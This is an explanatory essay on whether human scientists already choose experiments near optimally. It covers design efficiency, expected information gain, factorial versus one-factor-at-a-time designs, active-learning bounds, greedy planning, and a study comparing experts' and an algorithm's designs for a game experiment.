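# Is human experimental design already near optimal? What AI could add to the choice of experiments

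## The claim and what would make it true

Experimental design means deciding what to test, under which conditions, with how many samples and controls, and when to stop. These decisions matter because experiments use up money, materials, animals and instrument time, and often take months. Two laboratories with the same budget and question can learn very different amounts in a year if one designs better experiments.

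AI systems can now propose hypotheses, plan studies and analyse the results. How much this extra thinking speeds up science is disputed, because many of the experiments themselves take as long as they did before. A sceptical argument runs like this:

1. Scientists have more ideas worth testing than they have capacity to test.
2. The supply of tests is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage currently sets the pace, so that more of anything else helps little.
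3. Better thinking can then speed discovery only by getting more out of each test, through better choice and design of experiments.
4. Human scientists already choose and design experiments nearly as well as anyone could.
5. So better thinking has little left to add.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps before it.

### Are ideas plentiful?

The premise about ideas appears in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers. The essay argues that most scientists have enough ideas but struggle to know which ones to pursue. AI agents make conjectures easy to produce, but testing them remains slow because cells still need time to grow and reactions time to finish. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind,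 argues that the cost of one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physical validation will probably not follow unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Software can predict millions of new crystal structures, but a chemist still has to make each material and measure it. In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design and faster screening.

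In biology, much of the delay is waiting. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype, disease models that give no results until the animals have aged, queues for shared instruments, and ethics and biosafety approvals that also take months.

None of these works counts the untested ideas in any field, and Google DeepMind builds the idea-generating systems whose output it describes as abundant. The abundance may also be new. Imperial College London's *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* says that human expertise, data collection and theory-building have historically limited hypothesis generation in many areas, and that AI is now easing those limits. On that account, the premise is becoming true partly because of AI. How well the premise holds also varies by field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks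 and Reality*, guesses that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is intellectual labour, since a mathematician's experiments cost almost nothing. The sceptical argument therefore hardly applies to pure mathematics.

The word "ideas" also covers both plausible ideas and correct ones. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an evaluation of the autonomous research system KOSMOS in radiation biology, reports that two of the three hypotheses it checked failed, and warns that fluent wording can make a weak hypothesis look well founded. A laboratory can have many plausible ideas and still lack a way to rank them.

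### A good experiment needs a good hypothesis

This leads to an objection to the whole argument, which is that ideas and experimental design can't be separated as cleanly as the numbered steps require. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before the team had published, Penadés put the same question to Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's AI agents. Within two days it produced five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. The proof still came from the team's years of laboratory work, but a team with this list at the start would have known what to test first. Google DeepMind estimates that this would have saved years.

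The company's other example directly compares human and AI choices of what to test. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates based on his reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs work, Co-Scientist's list would include both by chance 30% of the time. Still, the example shows how an idea about mechanism can reduce the number of experiments needed.

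Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, shows that the dependence also runs in the other direction, with bad hypotheses leading to bad experiments. Cang asked two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, to recover an unknown equation with three input variables. The true curve was smooth except for a narrow peak covering 7% of one variable's range, and the starting data all lay outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, each model proposed equations and chose two new conditions to measure. Cang also gave each model its earlier equations, ranked by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

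Across 32 trials, Sonnet 5.5 took a measurement inside the peak region in 59% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 3%. Picking values at random would have hit the region in 82%. Always measuring the midpoint of the widest untested gap hit it in all 32, but that rule had the advantage of being given the variable that carried the peak. Sonnet 5.5 went on to recover the equation in seven trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in none.

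This happened because the models' hypotheses and their choice of measurements limited each other. With no data from the peak, the scoring favoured smooth curves. These curves gave similar predictions across the gap in the data but differed near one end of the range, so the models, especially GPT-6.1-Sol, tended to measure near that end. Without a measurement at the peak, neither model had a good reason to suspect one, so it had little reason to measure there. The problem was artificial and the models could not run code, so the scores are weak evidence of how AI would perform in a real laboratory. But the mechanism is general, and a long list of hypotheses does not help if they all share the same mistake.

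The remedy in Cang's test was to spread some early measurements across the untested range, whatever the current theories predicted, which is a choice about experimental design. So the objection makes the line between ideas and tests less clear, but it doesn't show that a new idea is always what is missing. If the right hypothesis is already on the list, choosing to test it is part of experimental design as defined above. Otherwise, a scientist needs either a new idea or an experiment that doesn't depend on having one.

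### What better thinking can change

How much researchers learn depends on their throughput (the number of experiments they run per unit of time or money), how much general insight they draw from the data they have, and how well they choose their experiments. That choice rests partly on explicit reasoning and partly on research taste, a learned skill at judging which experiments are worth running. Taste comes mostly from experience within a field, so a brilliant reasoner who is new to materials science would have to develop an instinct for which alloy to try next.

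Given these factors, the claim that better thinking helps *only* through better experiments is too strong. Better analysis can draw more from existing data, and good engineering can raise throughput. Improving one factor can also improve another. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses at a scale no single investigator could manage, and so improve the next design. A defender of the sceptical argument can accept all this and still claim that little remains to be gained from the choice of experiments. This narrower claim depends on human design being nearly optimal.

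Designing an experiment faster is different from designing a more informative one, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a study takes one week to plan and 25 weeks to run. An AI system that writes the same plan in a minute shortens the study from 26 weeks to 25, or by about 4%. A system that takes the full week but finds a plan that answers the question in half the running time saves 12.5 weeks. Many reports of AI helping with experimental design describe faster planning, which is useful to researchers but doesn't make each experiment more informative.

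### Design efficiency and its ceiling

"Nearly optimal" needs a number. Define design efficiency as the value obtained per experiment with the design used, divided by the value the best attainable design would give:

design efficiency = value per experiment, design used ÷ value per experiment, best attainable design

A common measure of an experiment's value is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that the experiment is predicted to bring. Whatever the measure, if current practice has efficiency *e*, perfect design can multiply the value of each experiment by at most 1/*e*.

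| Design efficiency now | Largest possible gain per experiment | Share of experiments that perfect design would save |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 times | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 90% |

The last column assumes that each experiment adds the same value, which is often untrue because we tend to learn less from later experiments on the same question. A method can be far from optimal and still be a large improvement. For example, raising efficiency from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the yield.

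The precision of an efficiency estimate matters much more when efficiency is low. If efficiency is between 0.7 and 0.9, the ceiling is between 1.1 and 1.4, and the sceptic is roughly right either way. If it is between 0.05 and 0.2, the ceiling could be anywhere from 5 to 20. Small losses can also compound, so a researcher who is nearly optimal at every step could still be far from optimal overall. A scientist decides what to test, under which conditions, on how many samples, with which controls and when to stop. If each of those five decisions reaches 0.8 of its best and the losses multiply, overall efficiency is about 0.33, and perfect design would yield about three times as much.

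### Optimal relative to what

The phrase "best attainable" hides three choices, and people who disagree about human design are sometimes making them differently.

Whether a design is optimal depends partly on the budget. A design that is ideal for a laboratory with a thousand samples may be useless to one with ten, and an experiment that looks crude beside the textbook ideal may be the best a laboratory can afford. *Scaling Science* (2026) treats what to learn next and how much to spend on learning it as a joint decision. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that an AI scientist has to judge whether the expected benefit of pursuing a hypothesis justifies its cost, especially when alternatives exist.

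Whether an experiment is near optimal also depends on the goal. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that the experiment with the highest information gain may not be the most urgent or have the greatest practical consequences. During an epidemic, a trial of an existing drug might teach virologists little but still be close to the best choice if the goal is to save lives.

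The hardest choice is what knowledge to judge a design against. A scientist shouldn't be faulted for not using a fact that nobody had. But the designer's own beliefs are too lenient a standard, as Cang's test shows. In each round, Cang compared how strongly the leading equations disagreed at the point a model chose with their largest disagreement at any point. GPT-6.1-Sol's median score was 0.92 out of 1, so its choices were almost ideal judged by its own hypotheses, but it found the peak region in only one of 32 trials. The disagreements at the points it chose were typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement.

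A reasonable middle standard is the best design that someone could have chosen for the same purpose, with the same budget and what the field knew at the time. This standard rises as tools improve. A human specialist could hardly be expected to find a clue to a better experiment in a neighbouring discipline's journals, but a system that has read those journals might. Human designs can therefore be close to the best that one person's knowledge allows and still fall well short of what the literature makes possible.

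### The case for a large gap and the case against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued an extreme version of the view that humans waste evidence in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of another universe, about four million bits in size, and a second picture arrives ten years later. A humanity somewhat cleverer than ours has a decade to think about each picture, and works out much of that universe's physics from a handful of them. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

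He accepts that one additional bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even within that limit, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one theory from about a million if each answer splits the remaining possibilities evenly. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that no physical machine could carry out in full. It covers every hypothesis a computer could express, weights each by its simplicity and updates on all the evidence.

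The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple example fails. The first few frames rule out a great deal, but frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. The frames also lack the evidence that matters, the attraction between the apples. At half a metre apart, that force is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a light breeze, so the video shows the apples falling side by side with no sign of attraction. If anything, this counts against the idea that masses attract. Simpler explanations, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship, fit the video just as well.

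titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. A mind fluent in the geometry of curved space would arguably find relativity at least as simple as Newton's law. But three frames cannot show whether gravity weakens with distance, and titotal is right that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made.

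The implications for experimental design are less obvious, because Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner only watches and learns from the data it is given. In reply, titotal notes that to detect the pull between two objects, Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. This is an argument for the power of a well-chosen experiment, but it gives no reason to think that people usually choose so well. titotal also grants that an AI with the same information could have reached the laws of physics "way, way faster" than humanity did.

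Yudkowsky also argues from history. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts natural selection, which needs hundreds of generations to achieve anything, with a programmer who designs a machine of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Thought replaced most of the real-world tests that evolution relies on. A sceptic in his dialogue *Surprised by Brains* cannot see how brains could optimise any faster than evolution, believing that judging a mutation must take millions of such tests. Yudkowsky thinks that rules such as "test ideas by experiment" contribute far less than the brain that applies them, so a better brain might eliminate many more of these tests.

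The opposing case is that such leaps cannot go on for ever, because every task has an optimal procedure and each improvement leaves less room for the next. Sorting is the standard example. A naive method needs on the order of *n*² comparisons to sort *n* items, and a good one needs about *n* log *n*. For a million items, the good method uses about 50,000 times fewer comparisons, and no further improvement of that size is possible. Scientists may already have made their great leap. On this view, human minds narrow the possibilities to somewhere near the best answer, computers do the laborious remainder, and a better mind could add little.

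The analogy is a fair warning against extrapolation, but it doesn't show how close human scientists are to the optimum. Computer scientists know that good sorting methods are near the limit because they have proved how many comparisons any such method must make. An optimum for experiments could exist whether human efficiency is 0.8 or 0.01. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone has to work out the best design for a specific problem and compare it with what people choose.

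## How an optimal experiment is defined and how much it can gain

Statisticians have had a general way to work out the best experiment since 1956, when Lindley published *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. The paper applied Claude Shannon's measure of information to experiments that aim at knowledge rather than an immediate decision. The experimenter writes down what she believes beforehand, works out how each possible result would change those beliefs, and scores the experiment by its expected information gain.

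### The formula

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the methods that grew out of Lindley's idea, define the gain from a design *d* in a form equivalent to this:

EIG(*d*) = H(θ) − average over *y* of H(θ | *y*, *d*)

Here θ (theta) is whatever the experimenter wants to know, such as which gene is faulty or how fast a drug leaves the blood. H is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. It is the sum, over all possible values of θ, of each value's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when θ is known for certain. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can single one out.

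H(θ) is therefore the uncertainty before the experiment, and H(θ | *y*, *d*) is the uncertainty that would remain if design *d* gave result *y*. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the formula averages this remaining uncertainty over all possible results, weighting each by how likely the experimenter currently thinks it is. The best design has the highest score. To compute the score, the experimenter needs a prior (her probabilities for θ before the experiment) and a model of how likely each result is for each θ and each design.

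The same quantity can also be written the other way round:

EIG(*d*) = H(*y* | *d*) − average over θ of H(*y* | θ, *d*)

The first term is the uncertainty about the result. The second is the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if θ were known. So a good experiment has a result that the experimenter can't predict, but that would be firmly predictable under each hypothesis on its own. An experiment whose result everyone can foresee scores zero, and so does a coin toss, because its result is unpredictable but doesn't depend on θ.

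This second form also shows that the gain has an upper limit. Noise can't be negative, so the gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the result, and a result with *k* possible outcomes has an entropy of at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes-or-no test therefore yields at most 1 bit, and a test with eight outcomes yields at most 3. Any reasoner needs at least log₂ *N* yes-or-no tests on average to single out one of *N* equally likely hypotheses.

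Information can also be measured in other ways. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure. Classical statistics mostly uses Fisher information, which reflects how precisely a model's parameters could be estimated from the data. Rainforth and colleagues point out that Fisher information usually depends on the true values of those parameters, which the experimenter is running the experiment to find.

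### One faulty gene among 64

Suppose a geneticist knows that exactly one of 64 genes is faulty and that all are equally likely to be the faulty one. Her uncertainty is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If she tests the genes one at a time, she needs about 32 tests on average. If she can test 32 genes together, the first test shows which half contains the faulty gene. She then tests 16 of the remaining 32, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, and finds the gene after six tests. No other design can do better on average, because each yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information.

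The first single-gene test has a 63 in 64 chance of coming back negative, so it yields only about 0.12 bits, while the first pooled test yields a full bit. Both strategies eventually yield 6 bits, but testing genes one at a time takes 32 tests, a design efficiency of about 0.18. The gap grows with the number of genes. With 20,000 genes, testing one at a time takes about 10,000 tests on average, while halving takes at most 15.

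Halving only works if the geneticist can test genes in pools, for instance by adding working copies of 32 genes to the defective cells and seeing whether the cells recover. If a pooled test costs more than about five times as much as a single-gene test, testing genes one at a time is cheaper.

The answers must also be free of noise. If each is wrong 10% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half for good. A yes-or-no test with that error rate carries at most 0.53 bits, so a geneticist who wants to be nearly sure needs more than 11 tests on average, some of which repeat or cross-check others. Testing genes one at a time is also unreliable at this error rate, because one pass through the 63 healthy genes would produce about six false alarms.

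The prior matters as much as the noise. If every gene independently had an even chance of being faulty, the geneticist would face 64 bits of uncertainty, and no design could beat 64 separate tests. If a specialist had good reason to put half her probability on one gene, testing that gene alone would yield one bit, as much as any pool could. A single-gene test that looks crude to an outsider may therefore be the best choice for someone who knows the field.

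### One factor at a time, or several together

Many experiments test how several conditions, or factors, affect a result. The most natural method is to measure a baseline and then change one factor at a time. From the 1920s, R. A. Fisher developed the alternative, factorial design, in which the experimenter runs combinations of all the factors.

Three factors, each set high or low, have eight possible combinations. If an experimenter runs each combination once, the first factor is high in four runs and low in the other four, and the difference between the two averages estimates that factor's effect. The same eight runs estimate the effects of the second and third factors in the same way. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 runs to get the same precision, four at baseline and four for each changed factor.

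In general, testing *k* factors one at a time needs *k* + 1 groups of runs, while the factorial design needs the equivalent of two. The factorial is therefore (*k* + 1)/2 times as efficient, which is twice as efficient for three factors and four times for seven. This assumes equal group sizes and no interaction between factors, meaning that the effect of one doesn't depend on the level of another. An experimenter testing one factor at a time can narrow the gap by assigning more of the runs to the baseline, which every comparison uses. With the best allocation, the factorial's advantage falls to about 1.9 times for three factors and 3.3 times for seven.

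*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of a treatment for depression. The trial's factorial design needed 632 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of any one component. For the same chance, a trial with one control group and a separate group for each component would need about 2,500 participants, and seven separate trials would need about 4,400.

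Efficiency is only half of the case for factorial designs, because changing one factor at a time from a fixed baseline can't reveal interactions at all. An experiment on ball bearings shows what this can cost. Engineers varied the heat treatment and the osculation (how closely the curve of the ring fits the ball), and measured the bearing's relative lifetime:

| | Standard osculation | Changed osculation |
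|---|---|---|
| Standard heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| Changed heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

Each change alone adds very little. Anyone who tested them separately and added up the effects would expect a lifetime of 26 from both together, and would probably not try the combination. The actual lifetime with both changes was 106. Manufacturers had made bearings of this kind for decades without finding the improvement.

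Still, one-at-a-time testing has a better version than the one textbooks criticize. If the engineers had kept each change that helped before trying the next, they would have reached 106 on the third run, provided that noise didn't hide the small first improvement. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared this adaptive method with a standard family of factorial designs in simulations based on 66 measured responses from 27 published experiments. They judged each method by how much it improved the product, not by how precisely it estimated each effect, and found that the expected gain depended on how large the experimental error was and how strong the interactions were.

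Bettonvil's *Full Screening Another View at One-Factor-at-a-Time Designs* shows that if no effect or interaction is negative and exactly one is positive, a variant of one-at-a-time testing can find the positive one among *m* variables in *m* + 2 observations. With ten variables, 12 observations are enough to search 1,023 possible effects and interactions. So even one-at-a-time testing, which textbooks call inferior, can be excellent when the experimenter knows that conditions like these hold.

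Full factorial designs also become too large as factors are added, since each two-level factor doubles the number of combinations. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* argues that this makes complex factorial designs impractical for many ecological problems. The usual remedy is to run a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Key nutritional factors and interactions during larval development of pikeperch (Sander lucioperca)* used 16 treatments instead of 256 to test eight nutrients in the diet of young fish. The researchers could still separate each nutrient's effect from those of the other nutrients and from pairwise interactions, but 16 treatments are too few to tell all the pairwise interactions apart.

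Researchers use these methods more in some fields than in others. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to sample sizes in animal research, describes complete factorial designs as the most common choice. *Emotional expression in music* used an algorithm to cut 14,400 combinations of musical cues down to a manageable set. It called such reduced designs rare in the behavioural sciences despite repeated recommendations.

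### Where the choice of test gains nothing

If the geneticist cannot pool genes, each test covers only one, and a negative result gives no information about which of the others is faulty. Every untested gene then offers the same expected information gain, so every order of testing is equally good. A perfect reasoner would need about 32 tests on average, the same as someone testing genes in random order. Halving worked because one result could rule out 32 hypotheses at once. In a search space without that kind of structure, intelligence cannot improve the choice of tests.

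Computer scientists have studied this contrast as active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled instead of receiving them at random. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, starts with a threshold on a line, which might be the dose above which a chemical becomes toxic. To locate the threshold with an error rate of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) if it chooses each one to halve the remaining range. For an error rate of 0.1%, that is roughly 1,000 random examples or 10 chosen ones.

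A small change to the problem can eliminate the saving. Suppose the positive region is an interval that may lie anywhere on the line, so the learner has to find two edges instead of one. If the interval is tiny, it could lie in about 1/ε separate places, and a negative answer rules out only one of them. Dasgupta pictures the hypotheses as a star, with "no interval anywhere" at the centre and one spoke for each possible position. Each query removes one spoke, so *N* spokes require *N* queries. A learner could guess correctly at the outset that there is no interval, but would have to check nearly every position to be sure. If the interval is wide, a few random queries hit it, and halving then finds both edges quickly.

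Cang's test of AI models used the same kind of problem, with a narrow peak in place of the interval. About 14 evenly spaced measurements along the right variable are certain to hit the peak, while even 24 random ones can miss it. Good design saves perhaps half of the measurements needed to find the peak, and far more of those needed afterwards to locate its edges.

Some of these savings remain when labels are noisy. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains that the savings remain exponential if each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half and the learner's set of rules includes the best possible one. For harder cases, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) describes exponential savings for some problems and little or no improvement for others.

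Hanneke (2025) has since proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, that when no available rule is perfect, choosing the examples always reduces the main term in the number of labels required, to a fraction proportional to the best rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the main term shrinks to a twentieth, up to a constant factor. Problems where design gains nothing are therefore less typical than they once appeared, though Dasgupta's examples still stand, because in them one of the rules is perfect and the labels contain no noise.

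### When the best next test is good enough

Scientists usually choose the experiment that seems most useful now, run it, and then choose the next one, rather than planning a whole sequence in advance. Computer scientists call this a greedy strategy. If it works nearly as well as the best possible plan, a scientist with good judgement about the next step loses little by not looking further ahead.

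Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified conditions under which greedy choice is provably good. The main one is that the expected benefit of a given test never rises as more results come in (diminishing returns). Tests must also never be expected to reduce the total value. Placing sensors one at a time meets these conditions, even if some may fail, because another sensor adds less new coverage when many already work. For a fixed number of tests, greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best strategy's expected value. No algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

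The natural greedy method for finding the one true hypothesis is to pick the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Golovin and Krause prove that its average number of tests is at most (ln(1/*p*) + 1)² times the minimum, where *p* is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof assumes a finite list of hypotheses, a known prior and no noise. For the 64 genes, the method finds the gene in six tests, which is the minimum. The bound allows about 27 times as many, or 160, which is far more than testing the genes one at a time would take. Earlier analyses gave tighter bounds, but all of these are worst-case limits, so they are of little use for predicting how well the greedy method does on a typical problem.

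It is also easy to assume diminishing returns where they don't hold. Golovin and Krause retracted an earlier claim that a marketing problem satisfied the condition. In their counterexample, one customer will almost certainly persuade another to buy a product, so giving the second a free sample looks pointless. Once the company learns that the persuasion has failed, giving the sample would gain it a customer. Similarly, a backup assay in an experiment may seem redundant until the main one fails.

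Greedy choice performs worst when tests are useful only in combination. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether two samples contain molecules of the same handedness, and each sample is equally likely to be left- or right-handed. Measuring one sample gives no information about whether they match, but measuring both gives the answer. A strictly greedy chemist would choose any third test that offered even a hundredth of a bit instead of measuring either sample. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that one such greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly for this reason.

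*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) found that both even splitting and greedy information gain can perform poorly when results are noisy. It proposed linking every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different conclusions, then picking the test expected to cut links with the greatest total weight. This method is still greedy, but the amount of testing it needs stays within a provable factor of the optimum. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) gave a guarantee for greedy information gain itself. The guarantee depends on how clearly the results can be told apart through the noise. If they are too hard to separate, the greedy strategy fails to select informative tests.

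So a scientist who always picked the most informative next experiment would often, but not reliably, come close to the best attainable plan. These theorems do not show whether scientists actually choose that way.

### Why nobody can compute the optimum for most problems

Even a single expected information gain can be hard to calculate. The computer has to simulate many possible results and, for each one, work out how probable it was across all values of θ, which usually takes another round of simulation. Rainforth and colleagues explain that, with the basic version of this nested method, making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much computing. Ordinary simulation needs about 100 times as much, and recent methods have matched that rate. The experimenter then has to repeat the calculation for all the designs she might use.

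Planning several steps ahead is much harder. With ten possible tests and two outcomes each, there are 20 combinations of test and result at every step. Five steps give 3.2 million possible sequences, and ten steps give about 10 trillion. Shortcuts exist for particular problems. For the general problem, Price and Zhou give an algorithm that needs at most about log |H| times as many queries as the best possible one, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, and show that doing better is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

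This limit applies to machines as well as people, but it leaves machines plenty of room. In their review, Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, which trains a neural network on simulated experiments before the real one begins. The network learns to choose tests for how much they add to the total information gain, and then picks each new test almost instantly. In published comparisons, it chose better designs than greedy methods did. Several of the reviewers helped develop the technique, and the comparisons assume that the simulator is accurate.

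Because the optimum is hard to compute, the "best attainable design" in the denominator of design efficiency is unknown for most real experiments, and researchers have to compare human choices with the best known method instead. They can prove this way that a gap exists, but not that there is none. The information ceiling sometimes limits how large the gap can be. For example, searching 64 equally likely possibilities takes at least six yes-or-no tests, so a scientist who needs eight could save at most two with a better method.

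Scientists seldom use formal design, partly because the calculations are difficult. Rainforth and colleagues, who call the uptake of Bayesian experimental design modest compared with its potential, also blame a lack of expertise in the fields that could use it, disputes about Bayesian statistics and a shortage of regulatory guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, issued its guidance on adaptive clinical trials only in 2019.

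### A design can be optimal for the wrong model

The expected information gain depends on the experimenter's model, and calculating it does not show whether that model is wrong. For example, suppose a researcher can test doses between a minimum and a maximum and assumes that the response changes linearly with dose. The slope is easiest to measure when the doses are as far apart as possible, so the optimal design puts half of the measurements at the minimum and half at the maximum. If the relationship really is linear, this design is three times as efficient as spreading the doses evenly.

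But suppose the drug works best at a middle dose and equally badly at both extremes. The "optimal" experiment then shows no difference between the two ends, and the researcher concludes that the dose doesn't matter. Repeating the experiment makes her more confident in the wrong answer. Putting a third of the measurements in the middle would have revealed the curve. If the line had been straight, doing so would have reduced the efficiency by only a third.

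Adaptive methods can make this problem worse, because they use the wrong model to choose new data as well as to interpret the old. Rainforth and colleagues warn that such a method can get stuck repeating nearly the same experiment. The AI models in Cang's test did something similar when they kept measuring near one end of the range. In 2023, Rainforth and colleagues found only a small number of practical remedies. Researchers are actively working on the problem, and recent proposals include *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

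A wrong model can also eliminate the large gains that theory predicts. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy describe a case in which the labels follow a fixed rule without noise, but the learner is not considering that rule. The exponential advantage of choosing examples then disappears, even if the learner is considering only two rules. They avoid this loss by letting the learner abstain on some cases.

This makes it harder to judge human scientists against a formula. A researcher who measures the middle doses "just in case" has a design efficiency of only 0.67 under the straight-line model, and a design optimised for that model would score higher. But if there is a reasonable chance that the true relationship is curved, the researcher's design is the better choice.

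## Choosing an experiment that separates rival explanations

When several explanations fit the existing evidence, a useful experiment is one where they predict different results. For simple problems, a computer can score every available experiment by how well it separates the explanations. Researchers can then compare the experiments specialists choose with the highest-scoring ones.

The most direct comparison comes from behavioural economics. In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) asked specialists to choose the settings of a two-player game that would best separate several theories of how people play, and then gave an algorithm the same problem.

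### A game with two adjustable settings

Each match of the game starts in state *a* or state *b*, chosen by chance. Only the first player learns which. He can play Stop, which pays both players 1, or Go, which passes the move to the second player. She then chooses Left or Right, and one of them gets the whole payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| State *a* | Second player gets 2 | First player gets *A* |
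| State *b* | First player gets 2 | Second player gets *A* |

The experimenter sets the top payoff *A*, anywhere from 2 to 6, and the probability of state *a*. Participants play three rounds, each against a new partner.

The researchers began with three theories from a 1996 study of the same game. In the first, both players reason correctly about each other and reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy. The second theory is the same except that the second player ignores what Go might reveal about the state, and the first player knows this. In the third, called fictitious play, players expect their opponents to behave as earlier opponents did.

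The settings matter because a higher top payoff, *A*, makes the first two theories' predictions more alike. Suppose the two states are equally likely and players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. A second player who ignores the clue in Go always prefers Right, because it pays *A* and Left pays only 2. The first player foresees this, so he plays Go in state *a* and Stop in state *b*. In equilibrium, he also plays Go in state *b* some of the time, hoping that she will choose Left. If he did so too often, she would take Go as a sign of state *b* and choose Right. A larger *A* makes Right more tempting, so he has to play Go in state *b* less often.

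| Top payoff | Go in state *b*, equilibrium | Go in state *b*, clue ignored | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 2 | 90% | 10% | 3.4 |
| 3.33 | 54% | 10% | 6.9 |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | 12 |

The last column gives roughly how many matches it takes for the odds to reach 100 to 1 in favour of the equilibrium theory, if that theory is true. This number also takes into account the second player's choices, for which the two theories' predictions differ by the same amount at every payoff in the table. On this simplified calculation, a game with a top payoff of 6 has a design efficiency of about 0.29 and costs more to run.

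The full problem is much larger, because ten players and three rounds can produce about 35 trillion sets of results. Scoring all of them for 400 pairs of settings and every combination of the theories' parameters would take about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations. Even a version with two players took about 72 hours on a supercomputing cluster. Balietti and his co-workers shortened the work by simulating 10,000 likely sets of results for each pair of settings and using a search algorithm to decide which settings to score. Their method took less than an hour on a laptop. The best experiment it found had a probability of 0.5 and a top payoff just above 2, at the cheapest end of the range.

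### What the experts chose

The researchers invited 811 people, mostly economists and behavioural scientists, to take a survey. They took the names from conference programmes, a summer course and university departments around Boston. Of those invited, 148 began the survey and 55 finished. Their suggestions agreed little and covered much of the available range. The most common choice was a probability of 0.5 and a top payoff of 6.0. The algorithm chose the same probability but a top payoff at the opposite end of the range.

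In January 2018, the researchers ran five versions of the game online with 14 participants each. They used the algorithm's best settings (with the payoff rounded to 2.0), its worst, a middling pair, the experts' most common choice and the settings from 1996. The versions with top payoffs of 2.0 and 3.33, both with a probability of 0.5, separated the three theories most clearly. The 3.33 setting came from the 1996 study, which had used an earlier form of the same optimisation method, so its success isn't evidence that unaided judgement works well. In the published version of the work, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2020) report that the algorithm's design needed significantly less data to tell the theories apart than the experts' design did.

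This is evidence of a gap, but the survey gave the experts little opportunity to do well. They took a median of about 11 minutes to complete it, and had been told in the invitation to expect no more than seven. Their median confidence in each setting was 2 out of 5. The survey described the theories in words, without the equations that the algorithm used. Its description of the second theory repeated a sentence from the first, so it stated both that the second player doesn't update her beliefs and that each player does. The survey measured quick professional intuition, whereas an economist planning a real study would normally spend longer and might simulate the theories or run a pilot.

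The experts may also have had a good reason to choose a high payoff. Economists generally accept that larger rewards make participants pay more attention, although some evidence suggests otherwise. In the algorithm's theories, the rate of mistakes did not depend on the payoff, so the algorithm could not account for any improvement in attention from a larger reward.

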